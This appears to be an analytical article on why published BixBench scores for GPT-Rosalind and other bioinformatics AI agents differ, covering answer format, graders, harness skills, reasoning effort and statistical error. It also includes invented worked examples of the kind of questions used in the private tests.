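The best measurement of how much multiple choice raises scores comes from bio-xyz's *bio-benchmark*, a public repository of test software and results. The organization bio-xyz develops the agent that Weidener and colleagues tested. In February 2026 it ran its agent through BixBench-Verified-50 eleven times and graded the 550 answers in all three formats:

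| Format | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 392 of 550 | 71.3% |
| Multiple choice with "insufficient information" | 468 of 550 | 85.1% |
| Multiple choice without it | 495 of 550 | 90.0% |

All three rows grade the same analyses, so the gain of 18.7 points has nothing to do with better biology.

On the full benchmark, Weidener and colleagues' agent scored 48.8%, and 64.4% with multiple choice without the extra option. That gain equals about 30% of the answers that had been wrong. A proportional gain for Phylo's GPT-5.2 agent would raise its score from 38.5% to about 57%, so the format could account for more than half of the gap, but probably not all of it.

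There is no direct evidence that OpenAI used multiple choice. OpenAI's label, pass@1, refers to the number of attempts and can apply to either format. Phylo describes BixBench as a test with short-answer questions, so Phylo's own runs most likely used the open format.

Ignoring the question format can lead to wrong conclusions about harnesses. Mirror Physics reported 89.2% for Axon on BixBench-Verified-50, using multiple choice without the "insufficient information" option. Axon runs on Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 65.3% in Claude Code when Phylo tested it. Mirror Physics credits its harness and code environment for Axon's advantage over the plain model. But format alone added almost 19 points to the bio-xyz agent's score, so the harness may account for only a small part of the 24-point gap.

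### The grader

Even with open answers, a strict grader can reject a result that a lenient one would accept. The company K-Dense published every miss from its run on BixBench-Verified-50, so it is possible to estimate how much the grader's strictness matters. Its agent, K-Dense Web, got 45 of 50 right and did about equally well with each kind of grader: 18 of 20 answers judged by a language model, 15 of 17 that had to match the reference text exactly, and 12 of 13 that had to fall within a range.

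Two of the five misses were very close. On one question, the reference answer was 5.81 and the agent submitted 5.831005059276599, which failed because the text did not match. The values also differed slightly, since 5.831 rounds to 5.83, although K-Dense treats the miss as a problem of format or precision. A grader that allowed a 1% error would have accepted the answer. On the other question, the accepted range was 55 to 56 and the agent answered 56.47.

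Accepting both answers would have raised the score from 90% to 94%. The other misses were larger. In one, the agent reported a p-value more than a million times as large as expected.

On this evidence, a more lenient grader raises a score by a few points, which can't explain a 31-point gap. The effect could be larger on the full benchmark, where more of the reference answers are doubtful, but none of these groups has graded the same full-benchmark answers both strictly and leniently.

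### Tools, memory and written skills

A skill here is a file of instructions for doing a recurring job, which an agent can use without any change to the underlying model. A skill for finding differentially expressed genes might include instructions to check that the counts are raw, confirm that the treated and untreated samples aren't swapped, and record the cutoff used.

Shao and colleagues measured how much such additions matter. They ran GPT-5.4 on all 205 BixBench questions with their full harness, and then again with parts of it removed:

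| Version of the harness | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with 78 skills | 162 of 205 | 79.0% |
| Plan fixed at the start | 148 of 205 | 72.2% |
| 30 general skills, none for bioinformatics | 123 of 205 | 60.0% |
| No memory | 116 of 205 | 56.6% |
| No skills | 87 of 205 | 42.4% |

With the same model and questions, the scores differed by almost 37 points, which is more than the gap between Phylo's and OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2. Changing the model made much less difference. With the complete harness, GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all scored between 77% and 82.4%.

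These results probably exaggerate what a harness can do in ordinary use. Shao and colleagues drew on their audit of BixBench when they wrote their skills. They say they did not include answers in the skills, but they did turn the ambiguities they had found into checks for the agent, and they kept notes on special conventions that some BixBench questions require. An agent with such notes has an advantage on BixBench that it would not have on new data.

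Removing a part from a system can also hurt its performance more than building the system without that part. Bioinfoysis divides the work among several agents that pass results to one another. Without memory, a later agent may have a record that an analysis is finished but not of which samples it used or what number it produced. A single agent doing all the work would be less likely to have this problem.

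OpenAI might have included something similar in its harness, because the Codex plugin it released with GPT-Rosalind is a package of skills for common research tasks. OpenAI has not said whether it gave the plugin to every model in its BixBench chart, but if it did, that could explain much of the gap.

#### Three models with skills

Zhang (2026), in *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, tested three models with added skills in April. All three runs used the same 50 questions, prompt structure, answer format and grading, but not the same resources:

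| Model | Skills | Web access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Claude Scientific Skills | No | 88% (44 of 50) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Scientific Skills | No | 84% (42 of 50) |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Scientific Skills and bioSkills | Yes | 98% (49 of 50) |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked under the same conditions, and their scores differed by only two questions. GPT-5.5 had an extra collection of skills and could use the web, so its lead of five questions over GPT-5.4 isn't necessarily due to the model. The web access probably helped a good deal. Zhang reports that the two offline agents mostly failed when they lacked outside resources, such as pathway databases or an organism's gene annotations.

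The experiment also cannot show how much the skills contributed to the score, because no model was tested without them. Phylo's 61.3% for GPT-5.2 is a poor baseline because both the model and the harness were different.

A similar problem affects *SciAgent-Skills*, an open-source collection advertised as raising the scores of agents such as Claude Code from 65% to 92% on "BixBench". Its results appear under a heading for BixBench-Verified-50, a much easier test. The 65% also matches Phylo's score for Claude Code, so the 65% and 92% may come from different testers using different harnesses.

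#### GPT-5.5's one miss

The question that GPT-5.5 missed depends on the sign convention for essential genes, which Axon also lost points over. In the file, a lower score means that a gene is more essential. GPT-5.5 correlated the genes' activity with the unchanged scores and chose the gene CCND1. To get the reference answer, it needed to reverse the sign of the scores first.

Reversing the sign can change which gene is the correct answer. Suppose gene A's activity has a correlation of −0.6 with the scores in the file, and gene B's has a correlation of +0.5. If the question asks for the most negative correlation, the answer is gene A. Reversing the sign changes the correlations to +0.6 and −0.5, so the answer becomes gene B.

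K-Dense's agent also answered CCND1 where the reference answer was CDKN1A, almost certainly on the same question. Zhang does not consider this a clear failure of analysis, and Shao and colleagues say the question leaves the direction open, but Phylo includes misreading the direction of essentiality scores among the real gaps in agents' knowledge. Phylo's reading is closer to ordinary English, in which a more essential gene has more "essentiality". But the file contains the unreversed scores, and a question that requires reversing them should include that instruction.

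With scores this high, BixBench-Verified-50 has little room left to show differences between agents. Mirror Physics already considers it saturated.

### Reasoning effort and repeated attempts

Reasoning models have a "reasoning effort" setting that controls how much they work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published a week after GPT-Rosalind launched, reports new BixBench scores and notes that OpenAI ran its models in a research environment with this setting at "xhigh", or extra high. OpenAI probably did the same for the GPT-Rosalind chart. Phylo does not mention in its post which setting it used, and a lower one would help to explain its lower score. It is unclear how much of the gap this would explain, because neither company published BixBench scores for one model at two levels of effort.

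Even OpenAI's own scores for the same model can vary. OpenAI reported 74.0% for GPT-5.4 in the same announcement, but had reported 73.2% a week earlier. The 0.8-point difference could come from a fresh run or a small change in the setup.

Some testers also combine several attempts. Mirror Physics ran Axon five times on each question and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 89.2% to 92.0%. Combining attempts cannot explain OpenAI's higher figure for GPT-5.2 if the chart's pass@1 label is accurate.

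### Comparing two BixBench scores

Of these causes, only the harness has a measured effect as large as the gap on the full benchmark, which makes it the strongest candidate. But multiple choice combined with higher reasoning effort might produce the same difference. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its settings or GPT-5.2's answers.

Until then, ranking OpenAI's scores against other people's is misleading. Shao and colleagues did this in the chart that ranks Bioinfoysis first. There, a GPT-5.2 agent beats Biomni Lab by 17.6 points, because the GPT-5.2 score comes from OpenAI and the Biomni Lab score from Phylo. When Phylo tested both agents itself, Biomni Lab won by 13.7 points.

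The table below lists the settings to check before comparing two scores. Its last two columns show what Phylo and OpenAI disclosed about their GPT-5.2 results, or what can be inferred from the numbers.

| Setting | Choices that testers have made | Phylo, February | OpenAI, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 296 questions, 205 questions, BixBench-Verified-50 or another revised set | Full benchmark, apparently 205 questions | Not stated |
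| Answer format | Open, or multiple choice with or without "insufficient information" | Short answers | Not stated |
| Grader | Exact match, range, language model or a mixture | Apparently a mixture | Not stated |
| Harness | Tools, software versions, memory, web access and time limits | OpenAI Agents SDK, without further details | Not stated |
| Skills | None, general ones, or ones written after studying the test | Not stated | Not stated |
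| Reasoning effort | Any level the model offers | Not stated | Not stated, but extra high a week later |
| Attempts | One run, an average of several, or a majority vote | Apparently one run | pass@1, number of runs not stated |

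## Whether GPT-Rosalind's lead on BixBench means anything

OpenAI presumably gave every model in its April chart the same questions and used the same grader, so those scores are easier to compare than scores from different testers. GPT-Rosalind (April) scored 0.751 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.732, a lead of 0.019. That is about four extra correct answers on the current set of 205 questions (0.019 × 205 = 3.9), which OpenAI more likely used, or about six on the original set of roughly 300.

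### How far chance can move a score

Researchers already have the answers to the BixBench questions, so a model's score is useful as a prediction of how well it would do on new questions of the same kind. A different set of 300 questions would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference.

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly. It gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, so its average is p. A correct answer is 1 − p above this average, and a wrong answer is p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is:

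p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the questions are independent, their variances add up, so the total number of correct answers on n questions has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of GPT-Rosalind's score on 300 questions is √(0.751 × 0.249 / 300), or about 0.025. For GPT-5.4 it is about 0.026. If the two runs are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.025² + 0.026²), or about 0.036.

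The lead of 0.019 is therefore about half a standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about 60% of such tests. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors, or about 21 questions here, before they rule out chance.

The lead is even less convincing on a smaller test of 205 questions, where the standard error of the difference rises to 0.043. The table shows the same calculation for every other model in the chart.

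| Rival | GPT-Rosalind's lead | In questions, out of 205 | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.019 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.023 | 5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.053 | 11 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.140 | 29 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.201 | 41 | 4.4 |

By this measure, GPT-Rosalind really did beat GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under OpenAI's settings, but the chart cannot rank the top three models.

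The top three may still differ in ability. The best estimate is that GPT-Rosalind is slightly better than GPT-5.4, but the 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from −0.066 to +0.104. With independent runs, a test would need about 4,200 questions for a lead of 0.019 to reach two standard errors.

OpenAI may have averaged several runs, which would reduce the error somewhat by evening out a model's luck on each question. The error from using a limited set of questions would remain. *OmicsBench* (2026), another test of bioinformatics agents, suggests that the choice of questions is the larger source of error. Average scores on its 97 tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.94, while scores varied little across three runs of the same task.

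### Comparing the models question by question

The calculation so far treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests. But they presumably answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The lead depends only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose that GPT-Rosalind got 154 of 205 questions right and GPT-5.4 got 150. Let b be the number that only GPT-Rosalind got right and c the number that only GPT-5.4 got right. The lead is (b − c) / 205, and its standard error is:

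√(b + c − (b − c)² / 205) / 205

Many values of b and c give a lead of four questions. The last column shows how often two equally good models would split their disagreements at least this unevenly.

| Only GPT-Rosalind right | Only GPT-5.4 right | Standard error | Lead in standard errors | Chance of such a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 37 | 0.043 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 22 | 18 | 0.031 | 0.6 | 64% |
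| 8 | 4 | 0.017 | 1.2 | 39% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 13% |

The first row is roughly what to expect if the models' answers were unrelated, so its standard error matches the earlier one. Two models from the same company probably agree more often than that, so one of the middle rows is more realistic.

The last row shows the best possible case for GPT-Rosalind, in which it correctly answered every question that GPT-5.4 did, plus four more. Even then, chance would produce such a split about one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land on the same side. So if OpenAI ran each model once on 205 questions, a four-question lead could not meet the usual 5% standard, whatever the pattern of answers. On 300 questions, a split of six to none would just meet it, with a probability of about 3%.

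Paired comparisons can detect small differences when the results being compared are closely related. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, Claude Opus 5 regraded answers to 20 tasks that another model had already graded. Answers from one system, GLM 5.2, scored 0.025 higher with the new grader (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.045). That shift is only slightly larger than GPT-Rosalind's lead, but 20 tasks were enough to detect it because both graders read the same answers. Pairing would help less on BixBench because two models write different answers.

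### Questions that share a dataset

The formulas also assume that each question is separate evidence, but the 205 questions come from only 54 datasets, according to one table in the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, although its text gives 61. An agent that misreads a file may get every question about it wrong.

With m questions per dataset, the standard error grows by a factor of about:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

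Here ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same dataset, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With 54 datasets, m is about 3.8. A moderate correlation of 0.3 would raise the standard error of the difference from 0.043 to 0.059. A correlation of 1 would raise it to 0.084, because the test would effectively have only 54 questions.

In the RNA scenario, for example, six answers depend on one table. If GPT-Rosalind built that table correctly and GPT-5.4 didn't, this alone would give GPT-Rosalind six extra correct answers, more than its whole lead over GPT-5.4 on a 205-question test. The lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro holds up even with a correlation of 1, at 2.2 standard errors, but the lead over GPT-5 would fall to 1.6.

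### What OpenAI would have to publish

OpenAI's launch text gives no error margin for BixBench. Comparing the models on the same questions probably makes the true margin smaller than the simple formula suggests, while having some questions share a dataset probably makes it larger. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a table with one row for each of the 205 questions, showing the question's dataset, how many times each model tried it and how many times each got it right. The questions are already public, so the table would give away very little.

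Anyone could then estimate the error in GPT-Rosalind's lead by drawing 54 datasets at random from the 54, allowing repeats, and calculating the lead on their questions. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the leads would give a confidence interval that accounts for both pairing and shared datasets. If the interval excluded zero, luck in the choice of questions would be an unlikely explanation for the lead.

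Some testers already report more statistical detail than OpenAI did. *OmicsBench* uses three runs per task and gives 95% confidence intervals calculated across tasks, and Koch and colleagues give standard errors for BixBench3.

Mirror Physics gives its agent's majority-vote score on BixBench-Verified-50 as 92.0% ± 1.4%, and says the margin comes from resampling questions. But 92% is 46 of 50 questions, and the formula for the standard error of a proportion gives 3.8 points for that score. Resampling the questions should give about the same. The 1.4-point margin may instead reflect variation between repeated attempts.

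### The missing rivals

Besides GPT-5.4 Pro and Anthropic's models, the April chart leaves out specialized agents such as Biomni Lab.

OpenAI's phrase "models with published scores" covers any model with a public result, regardless of who ran the test or how. It excludes models without public results and arguably also Biomni Lab, which is a system built around models.

The phrase doesn't fully explain why Anthropic is missing, because Phylo had already published a score of 39.5% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Adding that score and Biomni Lab's 52.2% would have made GPT-Rosalind look far ahead, but the comparison would have been unfair, since GPT-5.2 also scored much lower in Phylo's test than in OpenAI's. OpenAI was right to leave these figures out, but it would have done better to run the missing systems itself.

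Comparisons under similar conditions suggest that a Claude model would have come close. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 by two questions in Phylo's test of the full benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost to GPT-5.4 by two in *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*. Chance could easily produce either gap. Anthropic has criticized the reference answers, so it may have had little interest in publishing its own BixBench score.

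Biomni Lab could plausibly have come first. It beat the GPT-5.2 agent by 13.7 points in Phylo's test. If it kept that advantage under OpenAI's settings, it would score about 83%. But the advantage might well shrink, because OpenAI's settings already seem to have helped GPT-5.2 a great deal.

GPT-5.4 Pro, a more accurate version of GPT-5.4, might also have beaten GPT-Rosalind. On GeneBench, a test of multi-stage analysis in genetics, it scored 25.6% against 19.0% for the ordinary version, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5. A third of that gain on BixBench would have been enough to overtake GPT-Rosalind. But Pro's omission from the comparison may be routine, since the GPT-5.5 announcement also has no Pro scores for BixBench or for several tests of coding and computer use.

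OpenAI does not state in the launch text who measured the scores of the two outside models it includes, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If OpenAI ran them in a harness designed for its own models, they may have scored below their best. Settings can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on a test of learning unfamiliar games.

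### GPT-5.5 a week later

GPT-Rosalind held the highest score among the models in OpenAI's charts for only a week. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, reported that it scored 80.5% on BixBench, and again claimed the lead among models with published scores. The results table omitted GPT-Rosalind and had blanks for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although OpenAI had published a BixBench score for the Gemini model seven days earlier.

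GPT-5.4's score rose from 73.2% to 74.0% between the two announcements, a gain equal to more than 40% of GPT-Rosalind's original lead. Against the new score, GPT-Rosalind would lead by only 1.1 points, or about two questions out of 205, although its own score might also have risen if OpenAI had run it again.

Because the baseline moved, it is safer to compare each new model with the GPT-5.4 score from the same announcement.

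| Announcement | New model | GPT-5.4 | Gain | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | GPT-Rosalind (April), 75.1% | 73.2% | 1.9 points | Not stated |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5, 80.5% | 74.0% | 6.5 points | Extra high |

GPT-5.5's gain is more than three times as large, but on 205 questions it is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent, which is suggestive but not conclusive. GPT-5.5's 5.4-point advantage over GPT-Rosalind is also inconclusive, at about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be luck, just as GPT-Rosalind's own lead could.

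Other tests give mixed support for GPT-5.5's improvement. The same announcement reports gains over GPT-5.4 of 6.0 points on GeneBench and 7.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. But LatchBio's *scBench Updates*, a comparison of models on single-cell data, found that GPT-5.5 was much faster but not significantly more accurate. BixBench has only two single-cell questions, so GPT-5.5 could still have improved on the analyses BixBench tests.

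### Training a model for one field

GPT-5.5's score initially looks like a strong argument against specialized models. It came a week after GPT-Rosalind's launch, from a general model that ordinary paying customers could use.

A plausible reason is that much of the work in a BixBench question is writing code, managing files and recovering from errors, and general training improves all of these. The gains on Terminal-Bench fit that explanation. On these figures, a laboratory that mainly wanted help with this kind of analysis in late April had little reason to wait for access to GPT-Rosalind.

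But to measure the effect of specialized training, a tester would have to compare GPT-Rosalind with the model it started from, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 doesn't do that. If the undisclosed starting model was GPT-5.4, the estimated effect on BixBench is the original 1.9 points, with the same interval from −6.6 to +10.4, which is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

BixBench is also a poor test of the benefits OpenAI was aiming for. So few of its questions are about proteins that a model could become much better at protein design without scoring any higher.

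GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (June) offers a cleaner comparison because its starting model, GPT-5.5, is known. It beat GPT-5.5 by 7.4 points on OpenAI's own test of laboratory protocols, so specialized training may help most with tasks unlike those in BixBench. A company can also repeat the specialized training on each better general model, so specialization need not compete with general progress.

### A mostly saturated benchmark

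By June 2026, OpenAI's own researchers no longer considered BixBench a good test of new models. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues described it as "mostly saturated by current frontier models". The numbers largely support this claim, although the researchers had a reason to stress the limits of older benchmarks because they were introducing a rival one.

GPT-5.5 missed about 40 of 205 questions. A new model would need about 15 more correct answers, more than a third of those 40, to beat it by two standard errors in an independent run. Some of the 40 questions probably have faulty reference answers, given how many faults the audits found. There could therefore be too few questions left to show that a much better model is better.

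However, BixBench is "saturated" only in favorable settings, since GPT-5.4 scored just 42% in the Bioinfoysis harness without skills. With a basic harness, BixBench can still separate good systems from bad ones, although it may then measure the harness more than the model.

When Rodriques and colleagues launched BixBench in March 2025, they predicted that saturating it "would signify a major breakthrough in AI development for scientific research". Scores rose quickly, from 17% to about 80% in a little over a year, but the much lower scores on BixBench3 suggest that the breakthrough does not yet extend to whole studies.

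Few newer models have published scores on the full benchmark. The main ones are Kimi-K2.6 at 82.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 77.1%, both in the Bioinfoysis harness. Shao and colleagues call Kimi-K2.6's result state of the art and put it 7.3 points ahead of GPT-Rosalind, which they rank second. Including GPT-5.5, which their ranking omits, would have cut the lead to 1.9 points, or four questions, the same margin by which GPT-Rosalind led GPT-5.4.

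No scores on the full BixBench seem to have been published for the flagship models released later in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Testers have moved to harder benchmarks, but it is still hard to tell which of the top models is better when their scores are close. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* leaderboard of 5 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6% and GPT-6 Astra with 79.3%. Each score is an average of three runs on a test with fewer than 100 questions, so the gap between first and third place is again less than two questions per run.

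## The internal tests in chemistry, biochemistry and experiment design

GPT-Rosalind (April) also beat GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in all five categories of OpenAI's private tests, with the biggest gains in experiment design and chemistry, according to The Decoder. OpenAI showed the scores in a chart, but neither its text nor The Decoder's caption includes figures, so the written accounts give only the order of the models.

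Without figures, "biggest gains" could refer to percentage points or to the increase relative to the starting score. A rise from 60% to 72% is larger in points than a rise from 20% to 30% (12 versus 10), but it increases the score by only a fifth rather than a half. The Decoder most likely compared the bars in the chart, which would mean points, but the gains could still have been 3 points or 30.

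OpenAI describes the content of these tests in three sentences and gives no sample questions. The worked examples below are therefore invented.

### Chemistry

The chemistry questions cover reaction mechanisms, the series of steps in which bonds break and form as starting materials turn into products. Chemists who know a reaction's mechanism can often predict what will happen if they change an ingredient.

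For example, ethyl acetate, a solvent in some nail polish removers, splits in alkaline water into acetate and ethanol. Suppose all the oxygen in the water is oxygen-18, a heavier form of the element. Which product ends up with the oxygen-18?

Both products contain oxygen, so their formulas aren't enough to tell where the heavy oxygen ends up. Ethyl acetate has two parts joined by an oxygen atom, and a hydroxide ion from the water could attack the carbon on either side of that atom. The hydroxide attacks the carbon on the acetate side, which is short of electrons because it also has a double bond to another oxygen. The bond between that carbon and the joining oxygen then breaks, so the joining oxygen leaves with the ethanol and the heavy oxygen stays in the acetate.

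A model that had memorized only the products would have to guess and be right half the time. A score of 60% would be poor on a test of two-way choices like this one, but might be good on a test with open answers. OpenAI did not say which format it used.

A drug company also needs more from a chemist than skill with mechanisms. Writing about a later project with the company Molecule.one, OpenAI acknowledged that in medicinal chemistry "progress cannot be measured by reasoning alone", because a hypothesis has to work in the laboratory too.

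### Biochemistry and protein understanding

This category covers protein structure, the effects of mutations and interactions between proteins and other molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The mutations typically replace one amino acid with another.

Suppose an enzyme has leucine, an oily amino acid, packed in its core and lysine, a positively charged one, on its surface. One mutation replaces the leucine with aspartate, which is negatively charged. Another replaces the lysine with arginine, which is also positively charged. Which mutation is more likely to stop the enzyme from working?

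The answer is the first mutation. A charged amino acid fits badly in an oily core, so the protein may not fold properly. The second mutation swaps two similar amino acids in a place where charge isn't a problem. A model has to combine the chemistry of the amino acids with their positions in the structure to work this out.

A model could also get this question right by applying the crude rule that surface mutations are harmless. That rule fails for sickle cell disease, in which an oily valine replaces a charged glutamate on the surface of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The hemoglobin still folds, but the valine makes the molecules stick to one another in long fibers that deform red blood cells.

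A good test would include such exceptions, but preferably in unfamiliar proteins, since any large language model's training data includes text about sickle cell disease. OpenAI said the sequences in its RNA test with Dyno Therapeutics were unpublished, but it did not say this about the proteins in its internal tests.

### Phylogenetics

Joy Jiao of OpenAI told reporters that the company designed GPT-Rosalind to reason better in fields like biochemistry and genomics, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Genomics is not one of the five internal categories, and the closest is phylogenetics, which OpenAI describes as interpreting DNA sequences to work out how organisms are related.

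Here is the same stretch of DNA from three species and from an outgroup, a more distant relative that branched off before the three separated from one another:

| Species | DNA sequence |
|---|---|
| Outgroup | ACGTACGTAC |
| A | ACGTACGTGC |
| B | ATGTACATAC |
| C | GTGCGCATAT |

Counting differences suggests that species A and B are the most closely related of the three. They differ at three positions, while B and C differ at four and A and C at seven.

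But B and C share two changes from the outgroup, at positions 2 and 7. The simplest explanation is that both changes happened once, in an ancestor that only B and C share. C then changed at four more positions and A at one, for a total of seven changes. If A and B were the closest relatives, the two shared changes would require two extra changes, for a total of nine. The better answer is therefore that B and C are the closest relatives, and C looks so different because its DNA changed faster.

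Real analyses use much longer sequences, along with statistical models of how DNA changes. A test question could require a model to reason through a small case, run a program on a large one, or interpret a finished family tree. OpenAI did not say which of these its questions involve.

BixBench is a weak check on this category, because about a quarter of its current questions are about phylogenetics and comparative genomics. A 20-point improvement over GPT-5.4 on those questions would have given GPT-Rosalind about ten more correct answers, but it led by only about four on the whole test. The improvement on the internal test may have been modest, or it may have come from reading sequences, while BixBench mainly tests running analyses on data files. Chance could also have hidden a gain of ten questions.

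### Experiment design and analysis

In this category, a model has to interpret experimental results, notice the patterns an expert would consider important, and use outside information to plan the next experiment.

Suppose a laboratory tests whether a compound reduces a gene's activity, using cells that glow when the gene is active.

| Dish | Cells | Total glow | Glow per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
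| Untreated | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Treated | 500 | 25,000 | 50 |

The total glow fell by half, but there are also half as many cells, and each one glows as much as before. The compound probably killed cells or slowed their growth without affecting the gene, so the drop in total glow could be mistaken for success. A good follow-up would use a dose low enough to leave the number of cells unchanged and include a control dish that gets the same solvent without the compound, in case the solvent did the damage.

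Another expert might just as reasonably measure the gene's RNA directly. The grader therefore has to accept several good plans, probably by using a rubric. If that rubric gives a point for every sensible control, a long answer that lists ten of them will score higher than a short answer that picks the two a laboratory could afford. Experiment design was one of the two areas with the largest gains, so knowing how OpenAI graded it would be especially useful.

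Slashdot's *OpenAI Starts Offering a Biology-Tuned LLM*, which quotes a news report on the launch briefing, says that OpenAI tuned GPT-Rosalind to be more skeptical. That training could have helped here, since it should make the model more willing to tell researchers that a molecule in the body is a bad drug target, meaning a poor choice for a drug to act on.

A model should be skeptical of the glowing cells, but it can also score well on a test by being too skeptical. If 80 of 100 proposed targets were bad, a model that rejected all of them would score 80% without understanding any biology. A reader would need to know the proportion of good and bad targets, or see separate scores for each group.

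### Tool usage

The last category tests whether a model can choose the right programs and databases and use them properly. The Decoder names three of the resources in OpenAI's Codex plugin, which suit quite different questions:

| Question | Resource | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| What shape does this protein probably have? | AlphaFold | Predicted protein structures |
| Is this gene more active in a mouse's liver or its brain? | Bgee | Gene activity in different animals and tissues |
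| How tightly does caffeine bind to a certain human receptor? | BindingDB | Measured binding strengths |

After picking the database, the agent has to interpret the results. Suppose the caffeine search returns two measurements of the concentration needed for binding, 20 micromolar for the rat receptor and 5,000 nanomolar for the human one. The agent has to choose the human figure and convert it to 5 micromolar. Caffeine therefore binds more tightly to the human receptor, but an agent that ignored the units would conclude the opposite.

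This category is probably the closest of the five to GPT-Rosalind's training. Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's product lead for life sciences, said the company had trained the model on 50 of the most common biological workflows and on how to access the major public databases (Ars Technica, *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM*, 2026).

If the test questions came from the same 50 workflows, GPT-Rosalind had practiced for them and GPT-5.4 probably hadn't. That would be fair, since customers will use the model for common workflows too, but the test would exaggerate its advantage over GPT-5.4 on unusual work. OpenAI could measure this by leaving 10 of the 50 workflows out of training and checking whether the model improves as much on those 10 as on the other 40. It has not reported such a comparison.

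### What is missing from the description

A reader can judge a private test reasonably well without seeing the questions, given some basic facts about it. Nearly all of those facts are missing for the April tests.

| Detail | Why it matters | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | Chance has more influence on a small test | Nothing |
| Authors | Good questions need people who know the field | Nothing |
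| Grader | Strict and lenient graders give different scores | Nothing |
| Human baseline (experts' score on the same questions) | Shows whether a score is high or low | Nothing |
| Tools allowed | Web access or a database can supply the answer | The tool tests involve programs and databases, which OpenAI does not name |
| Repeats | Averaging several runs evens out luck | Nothing |
| Training on similar tasks | Practice may not carry over to other work | Training covered 50 common workflows; overlap with the tests not stated |

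The same gap between two bars in a chart could be anything from noise to a very clear improvement, depending on the number of questions in the test. Suppose two models score around 60% and one leads by 10 percentage points. If the runs are independent, that lead is about 1 standard error on a test with 50 questions, 2 on a test with 200 and 4.6 on a test with 1,000.

The lack of a human baseline matters because OpenAI talked about "expert-level" abilities at the briefing. According to Slashdot, this description was based on a handful of benchmarks. The launch text compares the model with human experts only in the RNA test, so the five internal categories provide no visible support for the "expert-level" description.

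The April text also doesn't identify the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 used for comparison, or their levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI noted in its system card for GPT-5.4 that the scores it listed for earlier models came from their latest versions and could differ slightly from the scores at launch.

OpenAI has described other private tests much better. In its June system card, OpenAI explains how it built TroubleshootingBench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Scientists with relevant PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used, changing several steps if a protocol came from a publication. They wrote three questions about each, 156 in total, and other experts reviewed the result. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, in which models predict whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The test uses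 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

Publishing these details would not reveal any answers, so secrecy can't explain why the April descriptions contain so little detail. OpenAI published the description of TroubleshootingBench in the June model's system card. The April model appears to have no system card, which might explain the missing detail.

### For and against private tests

The main argument for private tests is that their questions, having never left the company, are much less likely to contaminate a model's training data. Published questions and answers can end up in that data, and the model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. This is a real concern for the 0.751 score, because the BixBench questions have been public since March 2025.

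Private tests can also be closer to real work. A company can use experiments whose results aren't in any paper, as in Bio-Probe. It can build questions from its customers' problems and replace those questions when they become too easy. Safety is another reason to keep biology tests private, because some questions about dangerous organisms shouldn't be published. That argument is weaker for the April categories, where most questions are probably as harmless as the one about ethyl acetate.

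A test with secret questions can still be contaminated, because the developer has the questions and must keep them out of its own training data. OpenAI's June card therefore goes too far in calling the data behind a later test, LabWorkBench, "proprietary and thus uncontaminated". OpenAI does have a good reason to keep the questions out of training, since a contaminated test would mislead its own researchers.

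Using a test to guide development can also inflate the published score, even if the questions never enter the training data. Suppose a company trains ten equally good versions of a model, tests them all and releases the one with the highest score. If chance typically moves each score by 3 points, independently of the others, the released version will score about 4.6 points above its true level on average. OpenAI says in the June card that it designed LifeSciBench, a later test, to "measure and continuously improve" GPT-Rosalind's impact. It may have used the April tests in the same way. If so, it should have confirmed the final scores on fresh questions.

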